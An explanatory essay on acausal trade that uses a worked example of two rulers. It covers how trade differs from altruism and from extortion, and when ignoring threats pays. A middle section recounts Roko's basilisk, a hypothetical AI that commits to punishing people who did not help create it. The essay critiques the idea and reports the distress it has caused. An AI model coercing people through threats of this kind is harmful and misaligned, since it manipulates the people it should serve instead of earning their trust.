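A multiverse can supply a large number of rulers. In the example with three groups of rulers, Mara's help made each ruler in Oona's group two percentage points more likely to help, and each of the other tower-lovers five points more likely. With N rulers in each group, she gains 0.06 × N towers and loses 1 + 0.05 × (N − 1), so helping is worthwhile if N is at least 96. That many rulers could live on one planet. If both correlations were ten thousand times weaker, she would need about a million rulers in each group. The weaker the correlations, the bigger the world she needs for helping to be worthwhile.

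### Altruism under another name

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes an ideal agent as one that maximises expected utility, and concludes that such an agent "obeys something resembling utilitarian ethics". This confuses two meanings of "utility". A utilitarian counts everybody's welfare, whereas in decision theory an agent's utility measures whatever that agent wants, which for Mara is towers.

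A trader and an altruist may both plant gardens for someone else, but the trader has a reason to plant only if the other party's help depends on it. Suppose Mara learns that Ivo will build her three towers whatever she does. If she was planting only in order to trade, she should stop. If she was planting because she wanted Ivo to have gardens, she has as much reason to continue as before. An altruist might also choose to help whoever is worst off, while a trader would choose those whose help depends most on hers.

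A distant partner can only offer things to someone who cares about distant things, as altruists often do. LessWrong's editors observe that people wish long-dead strangers had not suffered, though they can do nothing about it. Someone who wants less suffering anywhere in the universe has more possible trading partners than someone who wants only a comfortable house.

### Gifts to imaginary partners

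Another LessWrong contributor described how one could trade by imagining a bargain, working out what commitments the other side would require, and then keeping those commitments. The contributor thought that imagining the trade they wanted was enough to narrow the possible partners from all plausible beings to those who would accept it.

It narrows only the list of partners Mara considers. It doesn't change which rulers exist or how they behave. She is trading with another ruler only if he is more likely to help her when she helps him. If she plants gardens for a ruler who would have built nothing either way, she gives up one tower, he gains three gardens, and she has simply given him a gift. If he would have built towers for her either way, they have given each other gifts.

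RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* suggests that readers mentally replace "acausal trade" with "prayer". This is fair as a joke about one-sided gifts, since an offering to a god who never notices offerings also achieves nothing. It is less fair to the contributor, who also required the other side to have enough foresight to imagine the same commitments. That requirement is sensible, and Mara has to begin by imagining somebody like Ivo.

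### Assuming that any resemblance will do

According to LessWrong's article on acausal trade, an agent's decision is strong evidence of what its trading partner will do, and humans can expect to find such partners because people are alike. A reader could easily conclude that the decisions of almost any two people strongly depend on each other.

Agents using the forum's favoured decision theories cooperate with themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily with DefectBot, a program that always defects. A participant made this point in the discussion where the puzzled reader asked about simulation, correcting someone who had said that these theories all cooperate. A person who always defects could share Mara's language, upbringing and love of towers, and she still couldn't infer anything about his choice from her own.

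Even a shared interest in decision theory may not help much. A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* distinguishes understanding a decision theory from implementing it. Suppose 90% of rulers understand Drescher's argument, but only a tenth of those act on it. If Mara's choice matches that of every ruler who acts on it and is unconnected with everyone else's, her dependence on a random ruler is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, which is below the one third she needs.

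Exact copies do depend on each other as strongly as the article says, and weak dependence can be enough when there are very many partners.

### Roko's basilisk

Many people first hear of acausal trade through Roko's basilisk, and some treat the two as the same thing. A 2014 article in *Slate* called the basilisk's threat "this sort of trade".

According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko discussed coherent extrapolated volition in a July 2010 post. This is Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure by which an AI could pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Roko argued that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and so might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them.

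Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, but later accounts often misrepresent his post as an appeal for donations. When another user said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for several years. The ban attracted far more attention than the post had. Outsiders inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument, though most commenters had rejected it. According to LessWrong's own account, critics have offered no evidence of widespread belief apart from the moderation itself, but the ban also made good information hard to collect.

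In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never thought the original argument was right, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. His 2010 comment sounds more alarmed. In it he wrote that the post potentially gave superintelligences a greater motive for blackmail, though he also doubted that anyone knew enough about them for this to happen.

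The usual objection to the basilisk is that once the AI exists, punishing people for past decisions uses up resources and gains it nothing. This is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory (CDT). Under other theories, the punishment could be part of a policy that people had foreseen and obeyed. But this would require that people could tell an AI that would really punish them from one that only wanted them to think so. If their donations don't depend on what the AI will actually do, it has no reason to punish anyone. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried.

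### How a threat differs from a trade

Suppose Ivo's planet has two old towers, which Mara values as much as new ones. Ivo could spend his year pulling them down instead of planting his own garden. He adopts a policy of pulling them down unless Mara plants gardens for him.

| What happens | Towers | Gardens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ruler considers the other | 3 | 1 |
| They trade | 5 | 3 |
| Ivo threatens and Mara gives in | 2 | 4 |
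| Ivo threatens, Mara refuses, and he pulls the towers down | 1 | 0 |
| Ivo threatens, Mara refuses, and he leaves the towers alone | 3 | 1 |

A trade leaves both rulers better off than if neither had considered the other. The threat can't make Mara better off, because at best she ends up where she started, and if she gives in she has one tower fewer.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what would have happened without the threat. The extorter does best if the victim gives in, but the victim is then worse off than in the default, and both are worse off if the extorter carries out the threat. The post adds that ordinary bargainers also threaten each other, because every offer comes with an implicit threat to walk away, but walking away only returns both sides to the default.

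The default isn't always obvious. If Ivo's people had always pulled down old towers at the end of each century, his offer to spare these two would look like a trade. One LessWrong contributor complained that if we can't identify the default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so not blowing up your car would count as a charitable gift. Another suggested asking whether the target would be better off being known for responding to such offers or for ignoring them. Mara benefits if others know that she responds to trades but not to extortion. This test seems more promising, though its proposer admitted that nobody could yet state it precisely.

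### Ignoring threats

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky said the obvious solution was to accept all positive acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. Ivo loses a garden if he carries out his threat, so he has a reason not to make it if he expects Mara to refuse.

Let u be the chance that he makes the threat if Mara is someone who would give in, and t the chance that he makes it if she is someone who would refuse. Suppose he always carries it out when she refuses. Giving in then leaves her with 3 − u towers on average, and refusing leaves her with 3 − 2t. Refusing is the better policy when

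t/u < 1/2.

If u is 60% and t is 10%, she can expect 2.8 towers on average if she refuses and 2.4 if she gives in. But if Ivo threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, t equals u and she does better by giving in. One objection to ignoring threats is that blackmailers could commit to making threats regardless of whether their targets would give in, which would raise t.

Yudkowsky has suggested a less absolute policy for unfair demands. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 or else neither gets anything. If the other thinks $5 is fair, he can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person making the demand then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. The drawback is that both sometimes end up with nothing.

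Whether it is rational to ignore a threat is disputed. Schwarz objected that a blackmail victim can't choose not to have been threatened, and uses blackmail to illustrate the standard view in decision theory that being irrational can sometimes benefit a person.

Defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT), who judge policies rather than single acts, have not proved that agents following it can withstand blackmail in general. LessWrong's account of the basilisk acknowledges that UDT isn't fully formalised and that nobody has worked out how to define an equilibrium without blackmail. It also notes that an agent able to bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a threat it would be worse off carrying out. The basilisk does resemble acausal trade in this respect, since both rely on one party foreseeing what the other is committed to doing.

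### Reports of distress

Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that about once a month LessWrong's moderators meet a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it. One reader of the guide had been thinking about these ideas for around ten months.

The guide says that a human would have to simulate an AI in great detail to make a specific deal with it, and that vaguely imagining one "does not count". It also warns that looking for a complete refutation can keep the anxiety going, and recommends sleep, exercise, and talking to a friend or a therapist. One commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what might happen once advanced AI exists.

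Critch reports that a few people have told him that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames how writers have framed the subject, especially their preoccupation with the worst possible trades, and believes that no powerful hazard remains once people think about it clearly. The evidence on either side is anecdotal. The guide mentions about a hundred acquaintances who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. This fits Critch's view, but people who find the subject upsetting may have stopped discussing it.
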